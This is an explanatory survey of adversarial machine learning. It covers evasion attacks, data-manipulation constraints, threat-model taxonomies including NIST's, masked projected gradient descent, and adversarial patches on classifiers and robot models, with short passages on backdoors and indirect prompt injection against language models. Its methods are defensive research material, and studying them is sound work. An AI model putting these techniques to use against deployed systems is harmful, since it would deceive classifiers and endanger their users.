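# Evasion attacks and data-manipulation constraints in adversarial machine learning threat models

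## Evasion attacks and the parts of a threat model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. One of its oldest subjects is the evasion attack, in which an attacker changes an input to an already trained model so that the model gets it wrong. A spammer who rewords an email until the filter lets it through carries out an evasion attack. So does a malware author who pads a malicious PDF with harmless objects, or a person who alters a photograph of a detergent bottle so that a recognition system labels it a cup.

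The attacker in these cases does not change the model and can change the input only in limited ways. The spam still has to advertise something, and the PDF still has to open and run its malicious code. These limits, which come from the application, are called data-manipulation constraints.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to attack them

Most of the early work concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes such as spam and legitimate mail. A classifier represents each input as numbers called features. An email's features might be a 1 or a 0 for each word in a dictionary, depending on whether the word occurs in the email. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied the simplest kind, the linear classifier, which has a weight wᵢ for every feature and a threshold T. The score of an input x is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the classifier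 labels x malicious if the score exceeds T. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set their thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate messages in their test set. They attributed this high rate partly to inconsistent labelling by volunteers.

Suppose a spam email scores 7 and the filter's threshold is 5. Deleting a word with weight 3 or adding a word with weight −3 lowers the score to 4, which gets the email through, but the spammer would struggle to delete some words, such as the name of the product. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) adds that a score just under the threshold is a poor attack, because the defender can undo it by lowering the threshold slightly. The attacker in that paper therefore lowers the score as far as the constraints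 allow.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data or the training process and so changes the model itself. In spam filtering, the same edit can serve both purposes. A spammer commits evasion by adding words typical of legitimate mail to a message so that it may get through a trained filter. If messages full of such words enter the training set with the label "spam", the filter learns to block legitimate mail that contains them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, lists this second technique among the earliest poisoning attacks.

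### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli's version, which builds on a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues began in 2006, is now a common reference point.

The attacker's goal may be an integrity violation, where a malicious input gets past a system that otherwise works normally, an availability violation, where the system stops serving its legitimate users, or a privacy violation, where the attacker extracts confidential information about the model, its users or its data. The goal also determines what counts as success, which may be a specific error, such as classifying the detergent as a cup, or any wrong answer.

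The attacker's knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of them, which is the worst case for the defender. An attacker without the parameters can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, design the attack against the surrogate and hope that it also works on the target. This can work with very little data. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates for PDF malware detectors on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and evaded the target only slightly less often than with full knowledge. The conditions favored the attacker, since the files came from the same corpus and the target had labeled them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) later found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that simpler models typically make better surrogates.

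The term "black-box" has more than one meaning. Demontis and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the features but neither the training data nor the type of classifier, and who cannot query the target. Other papers use it for an attacker who sees only the model's outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Adding code that never runs to a malware sample does not help it evade a detector that monitors the program's behaviour, so the attacker must have at least some idea of what kind of features the detector uses.

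The attacker's capability matters most for this subject, and Biggio and Roli divide it into two parts. Attack influence is the stage at which the attacker can act, either on both training and test data (poisoning) or on test data alone (evasion). Data-manipulation constraints are the limits on how the attacker can alter the data they can reach. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets out an earlier form of the model that is more explicit about these constraints. The analyst must specify which features the attacker can manipulate and how far, and must account for the fact that some features cannot change independently of others.

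"Evasion" describes when the attacker acts and "data-manipulation constraint" describes what they may change, so a description of an attack can include both. An attacker who can shift every pixel of an image a little and an attacker who can only append objects to a PDF are both carrying out evasion, under very different constraints. Poisoners are constrained too, and a typical one can inject a small fraction of new examples into a training set but cannot edit the rest.

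### The feasible set

The constraints enter the mathematics as a set. Write x for the original input and x′ for an altered version. The feasible set Φ(x) contains every x′ that the constraints allow. If A(x′, θ) measures how well x′ serves the attacker's goal, given their knowledge θ, the best attack is

x* ∈ arg max A(x′, θ), over all x′ ∈ Φ(x).

For evasion, A comes from the classifier's scores. A classifier with several classes computes a score fₗ(x) for each class l and picks the highest. If k is the true class, an attacker who will accept any error solves

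maximise [ max over l ≠ k of fₗ(x′) ] − fₖ(x′), subject to x′ ∈ Φ(x).

The bracketed term is the highest score among the wrong classes. The classifier errs when the difference is positive, and a larger difference means a more confident error. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class t maximises fₜ(x′) minus the highest of the other scores. Poisoning can be written in the same form but takes much more computation, because A is then the model's loss on clean data after training on the manipulated points, so the optimisation contains a training problem.

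Attackers usually solve the evasion problem by following the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction and rate at which the objective changes with each feature. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient and, if the step leads outside Φ(x), moves to the nearest point in Φ(x). They repeat this until the objective stops improving. Demontis and colleagues use the same procedure for evasion and poisoning.

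What Φ(x) looks like depends on the application, but the standard recipe combines a limit on distance with limits on each feature. The distance limit, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, uses a norm of the change δ = x′ − x:

- The ℓ0 norm counts how many features changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one).
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
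- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

For δ = (3, 0, −4), the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 2, 7, 5 and 4. On images, an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit leads the attacker to change every pixel slightly, which looks like faint blur, while an ℓ1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

The per-feature limits, or box constraint, require x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub, where each feature has its own lower and upper bound. They can keep a pixel value between 0 and 255, for example. Setting the lower bound to a feature's original value means the feature can only increase, and setting both bounds to the original value fixes it, which matters when the attacker can modify only part of an input.

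In Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, the features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so they allowed the counts only to increase and capped each at 100. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector, which is the same at every point, so the attack raised the count of the most useful keyword until it reached the cap, then moved on to the next. A distance limit alone would not have produced this behaviour. Distance limits and bounds also don't capture how changes to features are linked, since adding an object to a real file may raise several counts at once, and a box constraint treats each count separately. Biggio and Roli say only that one can translate Φ into limits on feature values "in some cases".

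### From spam filters to images

The first systematic work on evasion, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for every change. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word added, so the spammer would add at most 20 words. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. In another condition, the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, and the filter missed 408. The two conditions also represented emails differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the tighter constraint alone. A filter that anticipated the word-adding attack missed 93, but it was given the adversary's exact penalties.

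Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the adversary knew the filter. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and let the attacker only send test messages, or queries, and see which ones the filter blocked. They measured changes to a message by the number of words added or obscured, in effect an ℓ0 distance. When the attacker could add or obscure any of 23,000 words, getting a message past one common type of filter took a median of 23 changes and 261,000 queries. Restricting the permitted changes to 1,000 frequent words raised the median to 34 changes but reduced the queries to 25,000. These figures exclude the runs, about one in six for this filter, in which the search never got started.

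In 2013 two groups independently extended the idea to nonlinear models, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also records. Biggio and colleagues came from security and wanted to know whether nonlinear malware detectors really resisted evasion, as some researchers then believed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They introduced the term "adversarial examples", and they posed the problem the other way round:

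minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here r is the change, l is a chosen wrong label and m is the number of pixel values. The attacker must now produce the wrong label while making the change as small as possible. This suited the question being studied, because a tiny change to a photograph cannot change what it shows, so if the label flips, the network must be at fault. The changes were almost invisible. On handwritten digits, distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

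Small perturbations, at first a feature of the experiments, then became part of how attacks were defined. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". *When Not to Classify* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks, included imperceptibility to humans in its description of test-time evasion in general.

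Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. An attacker who can choose any point in a feasible set does better to pick the one that the model misclassifies with the most confidence than to stop at the first one that fools it. Such attacks also tend to transfer better from a surrogate to the real target. The argument seems right for security. In PDF malware, for example, the attacker must preserve the exploit, but nobody inspects the keyword counts by eye. In images, though, keeping the perturbation small matters because it stands in for the condition that the true label has not changed. One of Biggio and colleagues' demonstrations turned a "3" into something between a "3" and a "7", and it is not obvious that a classifier that labels the result "7" has made a mistake.

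### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against attack strength. The evaluator picks a series of growing feasible sets, for instance by raising the maximum permitted change d_max in steps, then runs the attack at each step and records the remaining accuracy. At d_max = 0, the curve gives the ordinary test accuracy. Biggio and Roli show why the curve is useful with two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on clean data but becomes less accurate than the other as the attack gets stronger. An evaluator who compared only their clean accuracy would choose the one that is less robust to strong attacks.

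For the PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files raised an alarm. They then plotted the share of malicious files that went undetected against the number of keywords added, from 0 to 50. The linear detectors almost always missed malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Biggio and Roli show a similar plot for a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognises 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected inputs far from the training data helped against small perturbations but not against larger ones, which a test at a single small perturbation size would have missed.

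Biggio and Roli also argue that minimal perturbations support only statements about an average level of change, whereas a curve shows how far performance falls at a given budget. This is true of the averages that papers often report. But if an evaluator records the smallest successful change for every input, the share of inputs whose change is within a given budget is the evasion rate at that budget, so the curve can be drawn from these values. Transfer and movable thresholds are better arguments for maximum-confidence attacks.

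A measured curve also depends on the strength of the attack used to produce it. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which left the gradient too small to guide the attack. Evasion rose when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the altered files towards known legitimate ones. Šrndić and Laskov had reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files against a nonlinear detector, but they later broke such detectors themselves with the gradient attack. The true curve can therefore lie below a measured one. A curve also applies only to the feasible sets along its axis, so a plot of keyword additions does not show how the same detector would fare against an attacker who can also delete keywords.

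## How attack taxonomies classify what an attacker can do

Researchers sort attacks on machine learning into taxonomies so that defenders can compare them and decide which to prepare for. The main taxonomies all include some aspect of the attacker's capability. Most include the stage at which the attacker acts but not data-manipulation constraints, so attackers with very different access to an input can end up in the same class.

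### Stage and goal

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues extended their 2006 taxonomy in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which describes attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. Security violation separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Specificity ranges from attacks on one particular input to attacks on a broad class of inputs. Two values on each axis give eight classes of attack.

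Their examples involve a spammer and a filter that looks at individual words. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of the same words in a different order. The filter ignores word order, so training on the harmless message makes it more likely to let the spam through. If the spammer instead disguises the spam itself and leaves the training data alone, the attack is an exploratory integrity attack, the class that includes evasion.

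Only the influence axis concerns capability. Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the attacker can generate any input, arguing that security researchers should overestimate attackers rather than underestimate them. Their taxonomy has no axis for restrictions on this ability, though they acknowledge that many settings impose them. For example, the attacker can't choose the labels if people carefully label the training data by hand, and routers may alter or reorder the attacker's network packets.

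Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept the influence axis, added privacy as a third kind of violation and modeled the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker chooses two procedures, A(train), which contaminates the training data, and A(eval), which contaminates the data that the trained model classifies. An exploratory attacker uses only A(eval), while a causative attacker uses A(train) and may also use A(eval).

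With two procedures, the game can describe an attacker who has only one of them. When Huang and colleagues poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes so that it blocked legitimate mail, their attacker controlled some of the training messages but not the legitimate messages that arrived later. The game could also express any data-manipulation constraint by requiring A(eval) to turn each x into a member of Φ(x), but this would not change the attacker's classification on the three axes.

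Biggio and Roli summarise attacks in a table with rows for test data and training data and columns for integrity, availability and privacy. Evasion is in the cell for test data and integrity. Attacks that steal a model or reconstruct private data by querying it are in the cell for test data and privacy, and poisoning appears under both integrity and availability. They leave the cell for test data and availability empty, although Barreno and colleagues had an example that fits it, an attacker flooding someone's inbox. The table leaves out data-manipulation constraints, so an attacker who can change every pixel of an image is in the same cell as one who can only append objects to a PDF.

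### Which features the attacker can write to

Overestimating the attacker is safe for a defender who wants a guarantee, but it has a cost. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that it gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. Their alternative, the FAIL model, describes an attacker along four dimensions: knowledge of the features, knowledge of the learning algorithm, knowledge of the training instances, and leverage. Two of these are sets of features:

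R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable} and W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable}.

R is the attacker's feature knowledge and W is their leverage. One of the systems that Suciu and colleagues studied predicts which software vulnerabilities someone will exploit, using 72 features drawn from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. Anyone can post tweets, so the Twitter features are in W, but the attacker has no control over the databases. The analyst must also consider side effects, because an attacker who posts tweets to change how often a word occurs also changes the number of tweets, which is another feature.

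Suciu and colleagues applied the model to nine published attacks and found that six did not specify the attacker's leverage, including four of the five test-time attacks. They then measured how leverage affects an existing evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier. To simulate limited leverage, they discarded any changes within a border around the image. The attack's success rate was 80% both when the attacker could change the whole image and when they could change 62% of it. It fell to 34% when 41% of the image could be changed, and to 4% when 18% could.

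The digits sit in the middle of their images, which probably explains why the outermost pixels made no difference. The 4% is harder to interpret. On the attacker's own copy of the model, the success rate stayed at 80% however wide the border was, which suggests that the attack searched the whole image and its changes to the border were removed afterwards. An attacker who knew about the border would search only inside it and might do considerably better.

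Limited leverage weakens some poisoning attacks but not others. In the same paper, a poisoning attack on an image classifier succeeded 70% of the time without restrictions and 70% to 78% of the time with some features read-only. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the smaller changes made the poisoned images less conspicuous. Restricting an attack on an Android malware detector to the roughly 40% of features that come from an app's manifest file, however, reduced its success rate from 50% to 32%.

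FAIL also separates what the attacker can modify from what they can see. When Suciu and colleagues hid a three-pixel-wide border of the image from the evasion attacker, only 3% of the attacks worked on the victim, although preventing the attacker from modifying roughly the same border had not reduced the success rate. This comparison exaggerates the importance of seeing the whole image, because the attacker also had to train their model on the cropped images, which made it a poorer copy of the victim. Feature knowledge in FAIL covers both knowing that a feature exists and knowing its value, and an attacker may well have the first without the second.

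W also does not specify how the attacker can change a feature. It is the same for an attacker who can only raise a PDF's keyword counts and one who can also lower them. Suciu and colleagues treat limits on how much a feature can change separately, as constraints that vary by attack.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, uses a broader notion, the action space. It recommends formally defining the contest as a game in which each side has an action space and a cost function. It takes the attacker's action space to be the kind of inputs they can present to the model. This could include inputs made from scratch, whereas Φ(x) always starts from some original x.

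Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, focus more on where such rules come from. They accept that not every combination in their taxonomy will match a realistic attack, but they argue that anyone who studies a set of rules as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply, even if it only roughly outlines a real system and a motivated attacker. This requirement is hard to meet for small perturbations. An attacker who can change every pixel of a digital image can usually set each one to any value, so the limit on size must have another source, such as a person who would notice a large change to the image.

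Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, treat this limit as part of the attacker's goal. Their taxonomy, which they illustrate with vision systems for self-driving cars, reserves capability for the ways in which an attacker can feed changes to the model. They list three:

- Digital data feed: the attacker sets pixel values directly.
- Physical data feed: the attacker places objects where the camera will see them.
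- Spatial constraint: the attacker can influence only limited areas of the input.

An attacker can face more than one of these constraints. Together they define an admissible set 𝒜, and the attacker looks for the change δ ∈ 𝒜 that minimises an objective. The objective combines the error the attacker wants, how imperceptible the change should be, and the scope of the change, which may be a single image, a context such as snowy days, or most images.

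Biggio and Roli count the same size limit as capability. This classification makes little mathematical difference, since Assion and colleagues note that minimising loss + γ‖δ‖ with a suitable weight γ gives solutions similar or even identical to minimising the loss subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It matters more in a threat model, because an attacker can choose to make a more visible change for a better chance of success but can't alter pixels they have no way of reaching.

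### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy that is meant to standardise the field's terms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in a document also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones. For predictive systems they list six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples.
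- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates when many participants train a model together.
- Testing data control: the attacker adds perturbations to the samples that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker has no control over the labels of the training samples.
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm or of a library that it uses.
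- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and receives the model's predictions.

Combinations of capabilities and goals define the attack classes. An attacker who controls test data and aims to violate integrity can carry out evasion, while control of training data allows several kinds of poisoning. Backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that do. The attacker adds a pattern to some training samples so that the model associates it with the wrong class, then adds the same pattern to a test input to trigger the error. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker has the same access but does not control the labels. An attacker who controls the source code can install a backdoor through the code instead. Query access alone is enough for an energy-latency attack, which targets availability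 and belongs in the cell Biggio and Roli left empty.

This is more precise than the older influence axis. Biggio and Roli define a causative attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data. That definition fits a backdoor attack, but many other poisoning attacks don't require manipulating both.

The definition of testing data control, however, does not distinguish an attacker who can write to a whole sample from one who can write to only part of it. Vassilev and colleagues do discuss partial changes when they survey evasion methods, such as perturbing only a few frames of a video, and they explain that changes to programs and network traffic must respect the constraints of the application. But they present these limits as properties of particular methods and data types, not as differences in attacker capability.

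A defender therefore can't tell from the NIST class how much of the input to trust. Evading a malware scanner and evading the vulnerability predictor both require testing data control, but the malware author supplies the entire file, while the person posting tweets leaves the predictor's database features untouched. A defender could still rely on those features, which is why Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from uncorrelated sources.

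The scheme could record the difference with little change. It already lists one restriction on the attacker, label limit, to distinguish clean-label poisoning from ordinary poisoning. A similar entry for test data could state that the attacker can modify only part of each sample.

For generative systems, such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues drop testing data control and list training data control, model control, query access and resource control as attacker capabilities. They also add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may produce. An attacker who uses the system directly has query access, and one who modifies documents or web pages that the model will read has resource control, which indirect prompt injection requires. For these systems, the capability therefore depends on which part of the input the attacker supplies.

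Capability categories such as query access and resource control don't show how much of a model's input an attacker controls. An attacker with query access may control only part of it, because a user's message often follows instructions from the application's developer. Resource control covers both someone who owns a web page and someone who can only leave a comment on it.

Dividing systems into predictive and generative also means that some attacks can be classified in two ways. Vassilev and colleagues point out that generative models can do predictive work, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Suppose a seller adds a sentence to a product review so that a language model will rate the review as positive. In the predictive scheme, the seller has testing data control and the attack is evasion. In the generative scheme, the same access to the input counts as resource control and the attack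 is indirect prompt injection.

### Classifying attacks by their constraints

The data-manipulation constraints provide finer distinctions. Five are enough to separate the attacks that matter most for partial control:

- Location: which part of the input the attacker can write to.
- Operations: whether the attacker can overwrite, add or delete content there.
- Amount: how much they can change, measured by size, by number of features or by length.
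- Validity: what must remain true of the altered input, for example that a program still runs.
- Sight: how much of the rest of the input the attacker can see when they design the change.

Location, operations, amount and validity determine Φ(x). Sight is a matter of knowledge and affects which member of Φ(x) the attacker can find. Split an input into a writable part w and a fixed part c. An attacker who sees c can choose the altered part w′ that maximises A(w′, c) for that particular c. An attacker who can't see c has to commit to one w′ in advance, for instance by guessing N possible fixed parts and solving

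maximise (1/N) [ A(w′, c₁) + … + A(w′, c_N) ].

Assion and colleagues express the scope of a perturbation as an average of this kind, taken over images. An attacker who must choose a perturbation in advance never does better on average than one who can choose after seeing the conditions, and often does worse. If one sticker fools a camera only in daylight, another works only at night, and both conditions are equally likely, an attacker who knows the conditions always succeeds, while one who must choose beforehand succeeds half the time.

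The table shows a typical version of each attack.

| Attack | Location | Operations | Amount | Validity | Sight of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-norm perturbation | Whole input | Raise or lower any value | Norm of the change at most ε | Values stay in range and the true label stays the same | Full |
| Patch | One region of an image | Overwrite freely | Area of the region | A printed patch must still work when photographed | Often none, as one patch must work in many scenes |
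| Appended bytes | End of a file | Add only | Number of bytes | The program still runs | Full, as the attacker has the file |
| Universal perturbation | Whole input | Raise or lower any value, by the same amounts on every input | Norm of the change at most ε | Values stay in range and true labels stay the same | None of the particular input, only samples of similar ones |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, web page or message | Add or rewrite text | Length that the source allows | The system still retrieves and reads the text | Usually neither the developer's instructions nor the user's request |

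In NIST's terms, indirect prompt injection requires resource control and all the other attacks in the table require testing data control. The attacks could also be grouped by their constraints, which would put patches with injected instructions, because in both cases the attacker writes freely in one place but can't change the rest of the input and often can't see it. A universal perturbation has much more in common with a small-norm perturbation. The main difference is that the attacker creates a universal perturbation without seeing the specific input it will be added to.

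Appended bytes are a special case because the malware author can also edit the rest of the file. They add bytes at the end because changes elsewhere might break the program. If they find a safe way to edit the program's code, they can change more of the file. An attacker who injects a web page would have to break into another system to expand what they can change.

### A sticker on a road sign

Suppose an attacker puts black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues list a sticker attack on road signs among the attacks feasible in the physical world.

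In Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, the attack is exploratory, and it is targeted if the attacker cares only about this sign. The type of security violation is less clear, because Barreno and colleagues define integrity and availability attacks for systems that separate hostile inputs from benign ones, and neither a stop sign nor a speed limit sign is hostile. In Huang and colleagues' game, the attacker uses A(eval) and not A(train). Neither classification would change if the attacker could replace the entire camera image.

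In Biggio and Roli's taxonomy, this attack is evasion with a specific error. Φ(x) can represent the sticker through a box constraint that fixes every pixel outside the sign, a use of bounds they mention for real-world attacks. But a feasible set for a single image does not capture the requirement that the same sticker work in every frame as the car approaches and the sign occupies different pixels.

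In the FAIL model, the attacker's leverage is the set of pixels that show the sign. Their feature knowledge is also limited, because they don't know what else the camera will see. The model doesn't include the attacker's restriction to colours that a printer can produce. NIST classifies the attack as evasion through testing data control, the same class as an attack that edits every pixel of a digital image.

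Gilmer and colleagues would ask who the attacker is and why they are using stickers. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it or take it down. A study of stickers therefore needs to explain why an attacker would prefer them, perhaps because drivers and road crews would notice a missing sign but not a few stickers.

Assion and colleagues' taxonomy fits the sticker attack best. The attacker has a physical data feed under a spatial constraint, and wants a contextual scope because the stickers must work from many distances and in different light. The stickers must also look unremarkable, which the taxonomy lists as one kind of imperceptibility. But it records only whether there is a spatial constraint, so a coin-sized sticker and one that covers half the sign get the same description.

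The five constraints would record the size of the sticker but not how long it stays in place. The attacker can't adjust it as each car approaches, but they get another attempt with every car that passes.

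## When the attacker can write to only one part of the input

Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign changes only the pixels that show the sign. Someone who sends malicious network traffic chooses how many bytes to send, but not how many the server sends back. Both attackers have partial control, meaning that they can write to only part of the input. If all other limits stay the same, an attacker with partial control is weaker than one who can change every feature, but the other limits often differ too.

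### The mask

To describe partial control mathematically, let M be a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as the input, with a 1 for every feature that the attacker can write to. Let p be the attacker's content. The altered input is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Wherever M is 0, x′ keeps the value from x, and wherever M is 1, it takes the value from p. If x = (4, 7, 2), M = (0, 1, 0) and p = (9, 9, 9), then x′ = (4, 9, 2).

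Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, use this formula for patches on a robot's camera images. Biggio and Roli's box constraint does the same job when both bounds of every fixed feature equal its present value. To see that the two are equivalent, take one feature at a time:

- If Mᵢ = 0, the mask gives x′ᵢ = xᵢ. The bounds require xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, which has the same single solution.
- If Mᵢ = 1, the mask gives x′ᵢ = pᵢ, where pᵢ can be any valid value, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel. The bounds are then 0 and 255.

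Both versions therefore define the same feasible set Φ(x), and any attack that handles bounds also handles partial control without modification. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) suggested using the bounds to design stickers. The attacker optimises only the pixels the sticker will cover, then prints the result and attaches it to the object.

The mask formula does not limit how far a writable feature can move. The analyst can add a limit, such as ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, but has to decide whether the application imposes one.

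### Masked projected gradient descent

The standard way to attack under these constraints is projected gradient descent (PGD). With a mask, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original input, x′ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective at x′.
3. Set the gradient to zero wherever M is 0.
4. Take a small step along what remains of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit, attackers usually step by the same amount in every writable feature and use only the gradient's sign.
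5. Clip each writable feature to its valid range. If there is a size limit and x′ now exceeds it, move to the nearest point that satisfies all the limits.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer improves noticeably.

The attacker computes the gradient on the complete input, including the part they can't change, because in a nonlinear model the best change to the writable features can depend on the fixed ones.

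Melis and colleagues leave out step 3 and let the projection in step 5 return the fixed features to their original values. With a plain gradient step and only a box constraint, this doesn't change the result, because clipping treats each feature separately. The attacker should not search the whole input and discard the forbidden changes only at the end, because this can waste much of a size limit on features that must stay fixed.

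### Why fewer features can mean a stronger attack

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features with values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.1. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.05 shifts the score by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Another attacker can write to only ten of the features but can set them to anything. If they move each one by 1, the score shifts by

10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.0.

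The attacker who can write to only a tenth of the features has twice the effect. More generally, if all the weights are equal, an attacker who can move k features by up to R each has a larger effect than one who can move n features by up to ε each whenever kR > nε. In the example, five features would be enough to match the attacker who can write to all 100.

The ten features need room to move. If they all start at 0.5, each can move by only 0.5 in either direction, and the two attackers are equally strong. If the second attacker must also keep each change within 0.05, the ten features together shift the score by only 0.05, a tenth of what the first attacker achieves.

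An attacker who can write to fewer features is not necessarily weaker, because threat models that limit where the attacker can write usually drop the limit on the size of the change. On images, the size limit is meant to keep the true label the same and the change unnoticed. A sticker next to a banana doesn't change the true label, whatever is printed on it, and people who notice the sticker have no particular reason to think it is an attack. Network traffic often has no appearance to preserve, and the sender can double the number of bytes if the attack still works.

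### When partial control does weaken the attacker

Restricting the attacker to part of the input weakens the attack most clearly when the limit on the size of the perturbation still applies. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this on image classifiers. For each image, they chose a random subset of the pixel values, let PGD change only those, and recorded whether the classifier made a mistake. The largest test used 10,000 photographs, each with 150,528 values. At a given size limit, the success rate dropped significantly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values.

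They also found that a single quantity largely determined the success rate:

ε · (k/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ε is the size limit in the ℓp norm, k is the number of writable values and n is the total. The value of q is 1 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2 for the ℓ2 norm. To succeed as often as an attacker who can write to all the values, an attacker who can write to 1% of them therefore needs a limit 100 times as large under ℓ∞, but only 10 times as large under ℓ2. The ℓ1 norm is more complicated, and Godfrey and colleagues treat it separately.

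The formula comes from a linear model. If k features have equal weights of size c, an attacker within the limit can shift the score by at most ε · c · k^(1/q). In the 100-feature example with an ℓ2 limit of ε, an attacker who can write to every feature moves each by ε/10 and shifts the score by ε. An attacker who can write to only ten features moves each by ε/√10 and shifts the score by about 0.32ε. An attacker who searches all 100 features and then discards 90 of the changes shifts it by only 0.1ε.

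The pixels in this test were chosen at random from across the image. The features a real attacker can change are rarely a random sample, and they may affect the model's output more or less than the average feature does. Godfrey and colleagues point out that some subsets of the same size probably allow a higher success rate.

Partial control can also weaken an attacker whose changes have no size limit, if the fixed part of the input is enough to determine the classification. In the linear example, the ten writable features contribute between 0 and 1.0 to the score. If the contribution of the other ninety already exceeds the threshold for "malicious", nothing the attacker writes will bring the score below it. Certificates against patches also rely on bounding the influence of the writable part.

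### Adversarial patches

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) drops the requirement that changes be small and introduces a printable sticker that makes an image classifier output a chosen class. The sticker is designed to work anywhere in view and in any scene, so the attacker does not know in advance which pixels it will cover. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the method with an operator A(p, x, t, l), which applies a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the patch p and places it at location l in the image x. The attacker looks for the patch that works best on average over many images, transformations and locations. In the mask formula, M changes from one training image to the next while p stays the same.

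Brown and colleagues designed their patches with full access to several classifiers. In one demonstration, they put a sticker on a table and photographed it, and a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use patches to attack models that control robots. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, while world action models also learn to predict how the scene will change. Most of these papers report how often the robot completes its task, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

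Lu and colleagues attacked world action models through the visual encoder, the component that turns camera images into internal features. Developers often reuse publicly released encoders, so an attacker can know the encoder's weights without knowing anything about the rest of the model. Their attacker also knows how the robot prepares its images and has six frames from demonstrations of a single task, but never queries the robot's model. The attacker starts with a patch of random pixels and takes 500 gradient steps to push the encoder's output on the patched frames as far as possible from its output on the originals, clipping the pixels to their valid range after each step.

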